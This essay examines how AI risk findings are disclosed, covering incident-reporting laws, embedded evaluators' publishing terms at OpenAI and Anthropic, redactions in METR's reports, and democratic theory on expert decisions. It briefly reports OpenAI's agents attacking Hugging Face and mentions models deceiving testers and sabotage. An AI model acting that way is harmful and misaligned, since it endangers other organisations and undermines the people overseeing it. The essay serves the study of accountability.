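US federal law requires little disclosure of any kind. CNA explained in September 2026 that no general federal rule required AI developers to publicly report dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data. A model that tried to deceive its testers without hurting anyone would probably trigger neither duty. Members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require companies to report such behaviour.

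California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires more. A company that develops the most powerful models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessment. CNA puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but gets an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

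The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that could cause large-scale harm, and they report serious incidents to the authorities. They publish summaries of the model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety plans but send incident reports to the state within 72 hours.

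Sending incident reports to officials first makes sense because they may describe weaknesses that have not been fixed. But a parent or a hospital cannot tell from an anonymous annual total which company to avoid, and a bystander cannot use it to apply Lippmann's test of whether a particular company follows its own rules. These laws would serve the public better if they required companies to publish each incident report, with any dangerous method removed, after fixing the weakness.

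SB 53 handles redaction more carefully. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe what kind of material it removed and why. A lay reader can at least see that something is missing.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the leading developers promised to let in embedded evaluators with access to their systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have editorial independence.

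As late as 5 October, however, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

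Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides learned to work together. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major.

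Evaluators had already published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Retaliation can affect evaluators even when it isn't open. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and no US federal law currently requires the company to give any evaluator access.

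The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is direct evidence of this pressure. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up working there for six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

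METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This shows that a company can influence a report without vetoing any of it. Changes of emphasis and tone matter most to lay readers, who cannot read the transcripts and judge for themselves.

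### The terms the companies agreed

Anthropic gave its reasons for the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story. It said it wanted public accountability but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study the information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

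NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic was developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest level adds access like an employee's. Six METR staff received it, but they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

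In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, details its terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The agreements differ in what they let OpenAI keep from the public.

| Evaluator | What the company can remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
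|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined confidential details | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and every result about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and anything learned only from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it | That OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this or a redaction limits its conclusions |

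The permissions in the right-hand column are more useful to a lay reader than they may seem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them "meta-transparency" rights. They let an evaluator that cannot publish a fact report that the company refused permission, and Lippmann's test of inquiry depends on knowing about such refusals.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bans it from publishing results about internal models, and meta-transparency cannot make up for that. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but they have no way to learn about an internal one without published results. OpenAI could defend the ban as protecting unreleased products, but the ban covers conclusions as well as technical details. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public regulator.

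The rule about staff conversations has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report unless Apollo can establish the same fact independently.

Critics also objected to the limits on assessors' access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it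 expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

These agreements also expose a gap in the argument for restricted disclosure. A regulator that receives a finding in confidence may be able to delay a release or impose a fine, but an evaluator has neither power. If the company ignores its advice, the evaluator's main means of pressure is to tell somebody else. An evaluator that could neither publish nor report to a regulator could only advise the company, however good its access. OpenAI itself has said that public reporting can show people how companies evaluate and manage risks, in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

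### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove even when the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions. From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

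METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the content.

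Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

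McCandlish's second reason is serious because it concerns everyone's safety rather than the company's profits. But both reasons would lead to the same deletions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so outsiders could not tell which reason had counted for more in a particular passage.

The roadmap argument is a stronger reason to withhold how a company became faster than to withhold how much faster it became. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the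 private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, but someone who read only that sentence could have imagined a factor of 1.3 and would not have known that the company considered a factor above two plausible. A rival might be somewhat encouraged by the higher number but would not learn how to achieve it.

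In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public learned this only because METR had read both the public and nonpublic versions of the report and could say that they differed.

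Publishing a risk finding normally tells people about a danger and lets others check the claim. METR's report told people about the danger, but outsiders could do little to check the claim because evidence was redacted. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Additional readers help most with evidence of this kind. A company unwilling to publish it could give a second evaluator the same access and let the two evaluators publish their disagreements.

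Heavy redaction is sometimes justified. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage (deliberate harm by the company's own models) and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later sabotage report against four criteria. Such reviews give the public an informed opinion on redactions it cannot inspect, but the reviewer needs the company's permission to do future reviews.

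### Redacted reports or open research

Public risk reports with redactions are the moderate alternative to confidential reporting. The company writes a full assessment and publishes as much as it safely can, while an outside reviewer reads both versions. The practices described above suggest three improvements. The company could mark every gap and give the reason, as California requires. The reviewer could have the right to contest a deletion in public, as METR can. Each deletion could also have a date after which the company must release the passage or justify withholding it, as the Forum suggests for weaknesses in models.

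These reports take time. METR's review of claims about mid-July models appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later, even though the company cooperated. In a fast-moving field, a correction may arrive after the decision it should have informed. A company that expects publication may also write its full version cautiously so that there is little to redact, and readers of that version would then learn little from it.

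A more radical alternative is for companies to publish almost all of their research, including training methods and internal measurements, and withhold only a short list of things such as dangerous biology, personal data and the models themselves. Any competent scientist could then check a safety claim, and companies could not choose who examined them. Companies could also no longer delete material because it was commercially sensitive, so much of the evidence missing from METR's November report would be public.

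McCandlish's warning applies fully to this proposal, because a complete account of how one company sped up its research would help every other company do the same. Companies might also invest less in discoveries that competitors could copy immediately, or stop writing things down. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers are reluctant to take part even in confidential reporting without assurance that their competitors will too. Open research would require far more disclosure. If the law bound only American companies, foreign rivals would get their methods without having to publish anything themselves.

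A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could require companies to publish the measurements that bear directly on risk, such as how much AI is speeding up their research and how often their safeguards fail, each with its margin of uncertainty, while letting them keep most of their methods private. Under this duty, Anthropic would have stated in its August report that AI was speeding up its research by a factor close to two, and that the factor might already be higher.

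## The deliberative democrats' reply

Suppose a regulator receives a worrying finding in confidence, studies it carefully and lets the developer release the model anyway. Even if that decision is right, deliberative democrats think the regulator owes the people affected by it reasons that they can examine and dispute.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its best-known form in *Between Facts and Norms*, which appeared in English in 1996. Roughly, he held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a fair process of discussion. In his account, this discussion goes on for years in parliaments, newspapers and ordinary conversation, and slowly changes what people take for granted in later arguments. A published finding that hardly anyone reads at first can therefore still enter the discussion later, while a confidential one can enter it only if it leaks.

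### Why a correct decision is not enough

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, turned the general idea against rule by experts in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She restated the argument in two replies to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) and *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont, 2020). It runs as follows:

1. Laws force people to comply, and in a democracy those people have an equal right to be the laws' authors.
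2. They can see themselves as authors only if they can endorse the laws on reflection, or at least have some reason to think that whoever decides shares their interests, values and aims.
3. Anyone who imposes a policy therefore owes a justification to everybody subject to it, including people whose opinions seem foolish. Convincing other well-informed people is no substitute.
4. The fact that experts tend to decide correctly gives a citizen no reason to think that they will decide as she would.
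5. A system that expects citizens to accept the experts' decisions, whatever they turn out to be, therefore demands blind deference. It may govern well, but the citizens are not governing themselves.

The fourth step is the least obvious, because a reasonable person would seem to have reason to endorse any correct decision. Lafont answers that people can support the same decision for incompatible reasons, which commit them to different things. In her example, a law permits gene editing of human embryos, and someone who knows only that the law is correct cannot tell whether gene editing is harmless or has serious risks that its benefits outweigh.

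The same is true of a regulator that approves an AI model capable of giving a poisoner some help. It may have judged the help trivial, or substantial but worth accepting for the sake of medical research. A citizen who agrees with the first reason can still oppose a more capable model next year, while one who agrees with the second may have to accept that model too. If the regulator announces only its approval, neither knows what she has agreed to. As Lafont puts it, "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own."

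A technocrat might reply that voters consented to the arrangement by electing the legislature that created the regulator, and can abolish it later. Lafont does not think consent is enough, since people who freely authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they may change their minds.

### Trust with and without control

Lafont objects to deference only when it is blind, meaning that the citizen has no reason to expect the decision-maker to share their priorities. A citizen who knows nothing about the subject isn't necessarily deferring blindly in this sense.

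On Lafont's account, people can defer blindly to an AI regulator even if they understand the science. Suppose a woman could not explain what a capability test is, but supports the regulator because it has promised to delay any model that could help an amateur make a weapon, whatever the commercial cost, and she agrees with that priority. She is badly informed but has some control, since she can withdraw her support if the regulator breaks its promise. Her neighbour understands capability tests and trusts the regulator because its staff have excellent scientific records. He is deferring blindly because, although he has good grounds for thinking that they will get the facts right, he has none for thinking that they will weigh safety against economic growth as he would.

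Lafont would let experts make some important decisions, such as setting interest rates, provided that citizens have first settled the goals. In a pandemic, epidemiologists and economists can describe the available choices, but she thinks citizens must decide how much economic damage to risk to save lives.

Her argument supports less publication than it first appears to. The woman in the example needed to know the regulator's priorities and whether it was following them, but she didn't need to read any test results. A regulator could make its priorities known by publishing its rules. To show that it was following them, it would have to explain each decision, including the main finding and how it weighed that finding, but it would seldom have to publish details that would help an attacker.

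Lafont's account of courts suggests why it would not be enough for a regulator to announce a decision without explaining it. A litigant who loses a constitutional case still receives the court's reasons, which she can challenge in a later case or in public debate. Someone who opposes the release of an AI model has no such reasons to challenge if the regulator says only that the evidence is confidential.

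Lafont's argument also applies less directly to AI companies than to governments. It starts from the law's power to coerce, and a company that releases a risky model endangers people without making them obey anything. Dewey's public includes everyone seriously affected by the consequences, whereas Lafont gives the right to be an author of the law to those subject to it. Citizens can still demand reasons from the government that allowed the release. Her argument gives a weaker claim to people in other countries, who may face the same danger from a release governed by laws that are not theirs.

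### Judging the people who make a claim

The technocrat can still object that reasons are of little use to people who cannot assess complex evidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, answered that lay people can make a second-order judgement, deciding whom to believe without assessing the science directly. She required that someone with a high school education be able to apply her criteria for this judgement using the first few results of a simple web search.

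Anderson ranks speakers' expertise on eight levels. Lay people rank lowest, followed by people with science degrees and scientists from other fields. The highest levels include researchers who publish regularly in the field, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. A speaker also needs access to the evidence.

*Honesty.* Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past scientific fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

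A trustworthy researcher acts responsibly by sharing data and methods, submitting work to expert review and answering objections. A lay person can often tell when someone has not answered an objection. In Anderson's example, an opponent of evolution claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the opponent simply repeats the claim. If the opponent had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have responded to the evidence.

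Lay people can check for consensus among trustworthy experts by looking at reviews of published research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. If the experts agree, lay people should accept their view even if a few dissent. If they don't, Anderson advises suspending judgement.

She applied the criteria to climate change and found most of what she needed through Wikipedia. In one survey, 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming. The organizers of an opposing petition claimed more than 31,000 signatures, but only about 1,400 signatories said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who said they had doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

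### Two statements about one model

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer says that its new model gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. A nonprofit evaluator says that the model guided novices through several difficult steps. A school governor with no scientific training reads both statements.

When she compares the two sides' expertise, the result is mixed. A prize-winning machine learning researcher signed the developer's statement, and a virologist who publishes regularly signed the evaluator's. The virologist is better able to judge whether the laboratory instructions would work. But the developer tested the model for months with its safeguards removed, while the evaluator had only three days with the public version.

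To judge honesty, the governor should consider that the developer profits from a reassuring result. The evaluator also has a conflict of interest because it depends on the developer for future access, but that would tempt it to play down the danger, so it can't explain the evaluator's alarming statement. She should also check whether the evaluator's donors favour alarming findings. Then she learns that the developer ran five tests and described only three. There may be an innocent explanation, and she can reasonably expect to hear it.

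The developer next objects that the evaluator's "novices" had biology degrees. This is a proper reply, and the evaluator now has to answer it. If the developer had just repeated that its model was safe, it would have failed Anderson's test of responsibility.

Experts have not reached a consensus about a model that came out last month, so by Anderson's advice the governor should suspend judgement about how dangerous it is. She can still notice that the developer's claim is stronger than the evaluator's. Given the limits of testing that the *Singapore Consensus* describes, no set of tests could fully establish the developer's claim. The evaluator needed only to observe the model helping novices. That result may still matter little if the same novices could have done as well with a search engine.

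She could not have got this far without certain public facts.

| What she is judging | What has to be public |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Who ran each test, their qualifications, the version of the model they used and how long they had it |
| Honesty | Who paid for the work, who could change the report, and a list of all the tests, including unpublished ones |
| Responsibility | Methods in outline, objections and replies, and what either side refused to share and why |
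| Consensus | Results from several teams, and surveys or joint statements of specialists |

Very little of this would help an attacker, but some of it is missing from legally required reports, such as California's anonymous incident summaries.

The test of responsibility is harder to apply to AI than to climate science. Anderson counts it against researchers if they refuse to share data "for no good reason", but a developer may have a good reason to withhold results about biological weapons. The governor cannot see the data, so she cannot tell whether the refusal is justified. An outside reviewer could inspect the data and tell her, but she would then have to apply the same criteria to the reviewer.

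Lafont wants people to defer to decision-makers who share their values, but Anderson regards it as a failing when people believe scientists for that reason. A citizen can follow both only by separating the question of how dangerous the model is from the question of what the government should do about it. A report that combines the two questions, for example by describing a risk only as "acceptable", makes this much harder.

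### Gaming the criteria, or ignoring them

A technocrat has two good answers to Anderson. One is that interested parties can imitate the signs of trustworthiness. The organisers of the climate petition circulated a report made to look like an article from a leading scientific journal, with a false volume number. An AI company can do something similar without lying by hiring distinguished scientists and paying for favourable research. It can also answer every objection with something that sounds like a reply. The opponent of evolution who mistook early whales for reptiles would have passed that part of Anderson's test.

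The other answer, which Anderson concedes, is that most people will not bother to apply the criteria, or will apply them unfairly. The share of Americans who thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated rose from 30 per cent in 2006 to 48 per cent in 2010, while scientists grew more confident. She partly blames journalists who "balanced" scientists with their critics. In one study, nearly 60 per cent of articles on climate change in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9 per cent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland.

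Anderson describes a more damaging experiment by Kahan and colleagues. Participants saw the photograph and strong academic credentials of a supposed climate scientist and judged whether he was a trustworthy expert. When he said that global warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communal values agreed that he was, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he had the same credentials but said that the risk was low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second agreed.

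Anderson's remedies include spokespeople from varied backgrounds and news reports that state the facts before the false claims. She calls these remedies speculative, so the technocrat is right that publishing findings will not by itself lead most people to a sound view of AI risk.

This is still a poor argument for restricted disclosure. If the facts in the table were secret, the school governor would have only the company's reputation and her own politics to help her judge the same two statements. Secrecy also makes gaming easier. The petition lost credibility because a magazine could contact people who had signed it.

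Not everyone has to do the checking, either. Anderson's imaginary reader relied on Wikipedia's editors, and on a blogger who had checked a US Senate report's list of supposed dissenters and found that many were not scientists. Such intermediaries can serve millions of people who trust them, though this may be easier before an issue becomes partisan. In 1998, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed that global warming was happening. Ten years later, 76 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans did.

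### Inform a panel or inform everyone?

Some deliberative democrats would address the shortage of attention by giving a few citizens the time and help to judge well. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses an issue with trained moderators. Polling them afterwards shows what the public might think if it were well informed. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups benefit from members who think differently, and that a representative sample preserves this diversity. If so, a panel of a few hundred could judge about as well as a whole nation that had studied the evidence.

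Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to giving such minipublics the power to make binding decisions. Their supporters claim that a panel mirrors the population and filters out ignorance. She argues that the second claim undermines the first. Members resemble the rest of the population when they arrive, but then they learn and change their minds, often dramatically, while the process, in Fishkin's own words, "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched". By the time the panel votes, it has lost much of the resemblance that was supposed to justify its power. If its knowledge is the justification instead, a commission of specialists might know more still.

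She also doesn't think outsiders can trust the majority of a panel just because its members are "like them". Suppose a panel votes 60 to 40 to let a company release a model. The 40 are ordinary citizens too, and they heard the same evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side they would have joined.

Lafont overstates this point. If the panel is representative, an outsider who knows nothing else has a 60 per cent chance of belonging with the majority, which is some reason to expect to agree with it. Lafont accepts, in her reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, that someone who defers to majorities because this will most often get her what she wants is not deferring blindly. Her objection is stronger for people who know they hold minority values, since they are less likely to agree with the majority. Also, even a citizen who would have agreed with the majority has not heard its reasons.

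Panel members are also hard to hold accountable, because they represent only themselves and nobody can vote them out. Supporters point out that members of past panels have behaved responsibly, but Lafont replies that most of those panels only gave advice. Members with the power to approve a valuable product might face pressures that members of advisory panels never did.

Decisions that bypass the public may also be fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger over a single horrific crime. Lafont answers that European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have already made up their minds about it. If a panel on AI risk quietly persuaded a government to accept some risk, the public would be just as easy to inflame after the first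 accident.

Fishkin sees little point in a panel without power because he fears its recommendations would be "mere talk". Lafont wants campaigners to use such recommendations as evidence. If a panel adopts a minority's view after hearing the arguments, the minority can challenge the majority to reconsider. If an informed panel shares a public view that the law doesn't reflect, politicians can no longer dismiss that view as ignorance. But she doesn't want voters simply to copy a panel. In her example, a proposal wins 80 per cent of the vote instead of 65 because people with no opinion follow the panel's recommendation. If these people would otherwise not have voted, they make up about 43 per cent of the voters, and the result greatly exaggerates how many people had considered the proposal and liked it.

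*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision-makers by lot, suggests pairing a randomly chosen chamber with an elected one so that the public could scrutinise a bill before it became law. This answers much of Lafont's objection, because voters could punish the elected chamber. But it works only if the public also sees the evidence behind the bill.

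If a panel has the power to decide, full disclosure could be limited to its members. They would need the whole finding, the critics' case as well as the developer's, and probably some material too dangerous to publish. Everyone else would need only enough information to trust the process. That is still a lot, because whoever writes the briefing can steer the panel, and outsiders cannot judge whether the briefing was balanced unless they can read most of it.

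Lafont's view requires publishing the main finding and the reasons on each side to everyone, and using the panel to aid public debate. She also proposes "anticipatory" panels for matters that most people do not know they should care about, such as new gene-editing techniques. These panels would mainly identify what the public needs to discuss and leave the policy to others. An anticipatory panel on AI could read unredacted risk reports, and its members, unlike professional evaluators, would not need the company to invite them back. But if the panel could announce only that something in the reports was important, it would alarm people without giving them any reasons. So it would also need the power to have the main finding published.

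## The participatory democrats' reply

Lafont wants experts and officials to explain their decisions to citizens. Participatory democrats add that people affected by a danger often know things about it that experts don't, so leaving them out leads to worse decisions. Dewey made an early version of this claim when he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Later writers think that the people affected may also know why an expert's remedy will fail.

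In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk*, the political scientist Daniel Fiorino (1990) gave three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about risk. Participation may be right in itself, because people should have a say in what happens to them. It may improve decisions, because lay people notice things that specialists miss. It may also build trust, which makes people more willing to accept the result. Studies of British sheep farmers and American AIDS activists provide some of the best-known evidence for these reasons.

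### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, promising it would last about three weeks. In July, it made the ban indefinite. According to the Food Standards Agency (FSA), restrictions eventually covered about 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep across the UK.

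Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks had seemed long enough. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days. Officials had found lambs with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On clean grass, such a lamb would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks. The forecast assumed that the soil would trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass, as happens in the lowland clay that scientists had studied. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept taking up the caesium and the sheep kept eating it.

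The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the advice they received. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, reports several mistakes that were obvious to them:

- Officials told farmers to keep lambs longer on valley pasture, which was less contaminated than the high fells. Hill farms have very little valley grass. One farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs.
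- Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to see whether it helped. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for that reason.
- One official expected contamination to fall when the sheep were eating imported feed, and mentioned straw. A farmer told the interviewers that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.
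- Scientists kept advising farmers not to sell yet because levels would soon drop. Farmers who waited found that they had missed the period in which they could sell and still claim compensation.

None of these objections required knowledge of radioactivity. The farmers knew the conditions in which the official plan would have to work. They had learned them from older farmers and on the job, and nobody had written them down, so officials could not have looked them up.

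### What the farmers missed

The farmers did not catch the most important mistake, which concerned the chemistry of the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. Wynne thinks it is very hard to establish what the authorities knew. If the ecologists were right, officials could have avoided the error by listening to a wider range of scientists, without involving the public.

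Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex near the worst-affected hills. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much about the accident secret. Scientists answered that the caesium had the "fingerprint" of Chernobyl. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl, but about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. They presented this as conclusive evidence that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were partly right about Sellafield.

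Some of the farmers' reasoning was weak. One noted that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers drifted onto the slopes where contamination was worst. Many pointed to the secrecy that had surrounded the fire, which is poor evidence about the source of the caesium but a good reason to ask for data. They requested measurements taken on the fells before 1986. The agriculture ministry first sent them a document with only later measurements, and then some earlier figures from the coast. According to Nisbet, nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands. Admitting this would have embarrassed the ministry, but its evasive replies led farmers to suspect it was hiding high readings.

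Farmers later helped the teams that tested their sheep and discussed the results with them. They came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty, but they never regained their trust in central government. This cooperation did not end the restrictions. In 1997, farmers and other interested groups discussed alternatives with radiation experts and rejected many of them, so the controls stayed. Experts later shifted from measuring the caesium in each lamb to estimating how much radiation people received from eating lamb. They estimated that the most exposed consumers received no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. After a public consultation that drew 15 responses, the government lifted the last controls in June 2012, 26 years after it had imposed them.

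### AIDS activists and clinical trials

British officials ignored the farmers when it mattered most, so the Cumbrian case shows what they lost by not listening, but not what would have happened if they had. American AIDS activists did get into the meetings where researchers made decisions, and *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they did.

AIDS had no effective treatment in the mid-1980s. An early trial of the drug AZT had 282 participants, about half of whom received a placebo. Researchers stopped it in 1986, after 19 people taking the placebo and one taking AZT had died. Participants had strong reason to cheat. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) recounts that some pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug, and that others opened the capsules to taste what was inside.

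Cheating of this kind can ruin a trial. Suppose a drug would reduce deaths from 40 to 20 in every 100 patients, and half a dose has half the effect. If the two groups share their pills equally, about 30 in every 100 will die in each group, and the researchers will conclude that an effective drug does nothing.

Members of the protest group ACT UP, who demonstrated at Harvard Medical School in 1988, objected to giving dying patients placebos in drug trials. They also opposed rules that stopped participants from taking other medicines, and entry requirements that excluded many of the drug's eventual users. They argued that such rules were cruel, and that they were bad science because desperate people would break them. Like the farmers who warned about fences, they knew how the subjects of an experiment would behave.

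Epstein identifies four ways the activists won credibility. They learned the language of medical research; Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, began by listing all the words he needed to look up. They spoke for patients, whose cooperation the researchers needed. They combined moral arguments with scientific ones. And they took sides in a dispute already dividing researchers over whether trials should use carefully matched patients under strict rules or study the more varied patients whom doctors see in practice.

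Harrington (1993), in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, recalls that in November 1989 activists were not welcome at their first meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government-funded network that ran many of the trials. After months of struggle, they won voting seats on each of its committees. They also helped establish a "parallel track", which gave experimental drugs to people who could not join a trial.

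It is harder to say whether these changes improved treatment. Four years after that first meeting, Harrington wrote that many of the activists' original criticisms still applied and that new problems had appeared. One of the activists' victories was accelerated approval, which let regulators license a drug on early signs, such as blood counts, before anyone knew whether it helped patients live longer. Patients were well placed to say how much uncertainty they would accept in return for faster access, but they could not know from their experience of the disease whether an untested drug worked.

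As the activists gained influence, some of those who had mastered the science came to think more like researchers, and Epstein describes a growing distance between them and other activists. The leading figures were mostly white, educated gay men, who could not automatically speak for women or drug users with AIDS.

### What the cases support

Fiorino's claim that participation is right in itself doesn't depend on lay people being well informed. The farmers would have deserved to be heard about their livelihoods even if they had been wrong about the grass. The cases illustrate this claim but cannot prove it, because it is a moral one. They also raise the question of who should participate. Everyone who ate lamb had a stake in the restrictions, and a shopper's interest in strict controls could conflict with a farmer's interest in selling.

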